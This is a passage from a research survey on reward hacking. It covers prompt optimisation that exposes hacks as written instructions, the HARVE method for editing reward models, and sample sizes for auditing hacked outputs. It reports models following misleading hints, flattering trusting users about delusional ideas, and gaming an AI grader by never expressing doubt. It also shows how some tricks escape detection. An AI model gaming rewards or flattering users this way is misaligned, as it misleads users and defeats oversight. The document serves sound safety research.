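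The measure of meaning is less objective than it sounds, because it comes from another trained model that may rely on its own shortcuts. It also rewards a reviewer for repeating the experts' mistakes, and many human criticisms rest on false premises if PaperCritic's labels are even roughly right.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* leaves reviewers' final ratings out of its training data, because reviewers often change their minds after the authors reply. The final score may therefore no longer fit the first review, and a model trained on both would learn to give reasons that don't support its verdict. The same precaution would help any AI reviewer that learns from past decisions.

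### Putting the trick into words

Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of parameters that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimise the model's written instructions instead. An executor model answers a batch of tasks, then a stronger optimiser model reads the answers and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same tasks, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Any trick that earns reward then has a good chance of appearing in the instructions as a sentence, which a person can find and delete.

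They tested this with the executor Qwen3-30B-A3B in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards.

The first setting used multiple-choice questions. Half of them contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer. The second setting was based on Williams and colleagues' simulated users. Each user asked about a delusional idea, and stored notes showed whether the user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreeing with the trusting users and giving the sceptical ones a sensible reply.

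The third setting was a word game. The model had to link two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbours belongs to a common phrase, as "step" and "game" do in "step up your game". It then had to list every reason its links might be invalid. An AI grader read the whole response, including this self-criticism, so a model that admitted flaws risked losing reward for them.

The table describes the highest-scoring instructions in each setting. The proxy reward is the flawed one, and both rewards run from 0 to 1. The hacking rate covers only tasks where the trick was possible.

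| Setting | What the instructions said | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (six kinds of hint) | Follow the hint if there is one, whatever the facts | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | Agree with trusting users and correct sceptical ones | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chain | Call every link valid | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Instructions that caused frequent hacking generally stated the trick explicitly. The word-chain instructions, for example, included "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." Models trained with reinforcement learning stated the trick less consistently in their written reasoning, and with the delusional ideas they rarely explained why they corrected some users and not others. Biddulph and Carroll used an AI judge to decide whether a text stated the trick. The judge agreed with two human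 annotators on 88% of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

Another model then deleted the passages that described the trick. In all three settings, the proxy reward and the hacking rate fell on average, and the true reward rose. After this cleaning, one set of instructions about delusional ideas told the executor to correct everyone kindly and recommend professional help.

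But the cleaning model already had information about which trick to look for. In the published word-chain example, it removed the passage telling the executor to defend its links, but left in a sentence describing pairs such as "the car" as acceptable and high-scoring. The cleaned instructions still contained a way to exploit the grader, because the task had asked for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond their separate words, and "the car" is not one.

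Long instructions make such sentences easier to miss. Biddulph and Carroll therefore also had a model remove passages that did not affect the reward. This cut the best word-chain instructions from 1,787 characters to 663, and the proxy reward rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65.

The comparison with written reasoning favours the method in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that need no reasoning, so the trained models had little need to write them down. In most experiments, they also told the optimiser to look for reward hacks, because the models they used seemed to avoid suggesting any. They report that the instructions were still easier to monitor without that request.

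Some tricks never appear in the instructions. In an earlier version of the word game, the executor rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions said, so the optimiser did not have to mention self-criticism. In rare cases, instructions caused hacking indirectly, without describing it. A developer who repeatedly deletes the stated tricks and optimises again might select for unstated ones, though Biddulph and Carroll did not test this.

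Instructions also hold less information than parameters do. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions fully matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many answers from the executor. Developers could still use the method to look for loopholes before a larger training run. They can also give the optimiser answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so that the instructions describe what that model learned.

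### Editing the reward model

Another way to use outside information is to repair the reward model before training anything against it. This usually means training the reward model further on examples of the trick. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead edit it directly, without any training.

The reward models they edit represent each answer as a long list of numbers s, and calculate the score as a weighted sum, w · s. Liu and colleagues collect pairs of good and "hacked" answers and keep those where the reward model prefers the hacked one. The average difference in s within these pairs gives a direction for that kind of trick. They combine several such directions and reduce the weights along them:

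w_new = w − αPw,

where P picks out the part of w that lies along the tricks' directions. With α = 1, the score no longer responds to those directions at all.

Their test set, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of trick. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length almost exactly the same. Law students checked the results. The other pairs come from an existing collection.

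Before any editing, eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing caveats was among the most successful edits for misleading them. One model chose the honest answer over the overconfident one only 21% of the time. AI reviewers made a similar mistake by lowering the scores of papers with cautiously worded claims.

Liu and colleagues edited each model against its three or four weakest categories. They report that its preference for good answers in those categories rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than with the better of two kinds of further training. The eight results in their main table give somewhat higher averages, 24.0 and 16.6 points. Performance in the other categories rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. On a separate benchmark, seven of the eight models improved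 overall, but scores fell in some subjects, including one model's mathematics score, which dropped from 36.2% to 28.9%.

The edit could make new tricks possible. The chosen values of α ran from 1.10 to 2.50, and any value above 1 reverses the model's preference along the tricks' directions. At 2.50, a feature that used to add one point to the score subtracts one and a half. A policy trained against that reward model might learn to do the opposite of the old trick, for example by adding needless caveats to its answers. Liu and colleagues' main tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they can't show whether this happens.

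The edit changes the score of every answer, but the pairs test only which of two answers scores higher. A developer who accepts every answer above a certain score would therefore also have to reset that cut-off, using outputs whose quality someone has checked.

### How many outputs to audit

A developer can use audits just to measure the hacked share, without changing the training method. This takes far fewer of them. To estimate a share q to within a margin E with 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is about

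n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / E².

If the developer expects about 10% of accepted outputs to be errors and wants to be within three percentage points, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385.

The developer would draw 385 accepted outputs at random from the current version of the model and give them to an auditor who doesn't know which version wrote them. At ten minutes per output, the audit takes about 64 hours. If the auditor finds 39 errors, the hacked share is probably between 7% and 13%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 3,460 audits.

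The developer has to repeat the audit for later versions, because training changes which errors the model makes. The developer should also keep the audit's labels out of the training data. Otherwise the model could learn to satisfy that auditor, and the audit would overestimate the quality of the model's work.

The figure of 385 assumes an auditor who is always right. If the auditor flags a share a of the errors and b of the good outputs, the share of outputs flagged is

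m = qa + (1 − q)b, so q = (m − b) / (a − b).

The table shows how many audits it then takes to estimate a hacked share of 10% to within three points.

| Errors flagged (a) | Good outputs flagged (b) | All outputs flagged (m) | Audits needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 385 | 64 |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 635 | 106 |
| 77% | 23% | 28% | 2,977 | 496 |
| 53% | 47% | 48% | About 296,000 | About 49,000 |

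The last two rows use TASTE's agreement rates for the filtered judgements and for researchers' first impressions. These rows are only illustrative, because the rates describe comparisons between proposals. Still, they suggest that a developer should pay to make each audit more reliable before paying for more audits.

The calculation also requires a and b, which nobody can measure for a matter of opinion, because doing so would require the answer key that the audit is meant to replace. In that case, the developer can report only how often careful auditors would reject what the judge accepted, not how many of those rejections are right.

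A random sample can also miss errors that affect few people. If 2% of a chatbot's accepted replies go to users who are easily led, a sample of 385 would contain about eight of them. Even if half of those eight were harmful, they would add only about one percentage point to the overall estimate. To measure the hacked share for that group to within three points, the developer would need a way to identify those users and about 1,070 audits of replies to them.
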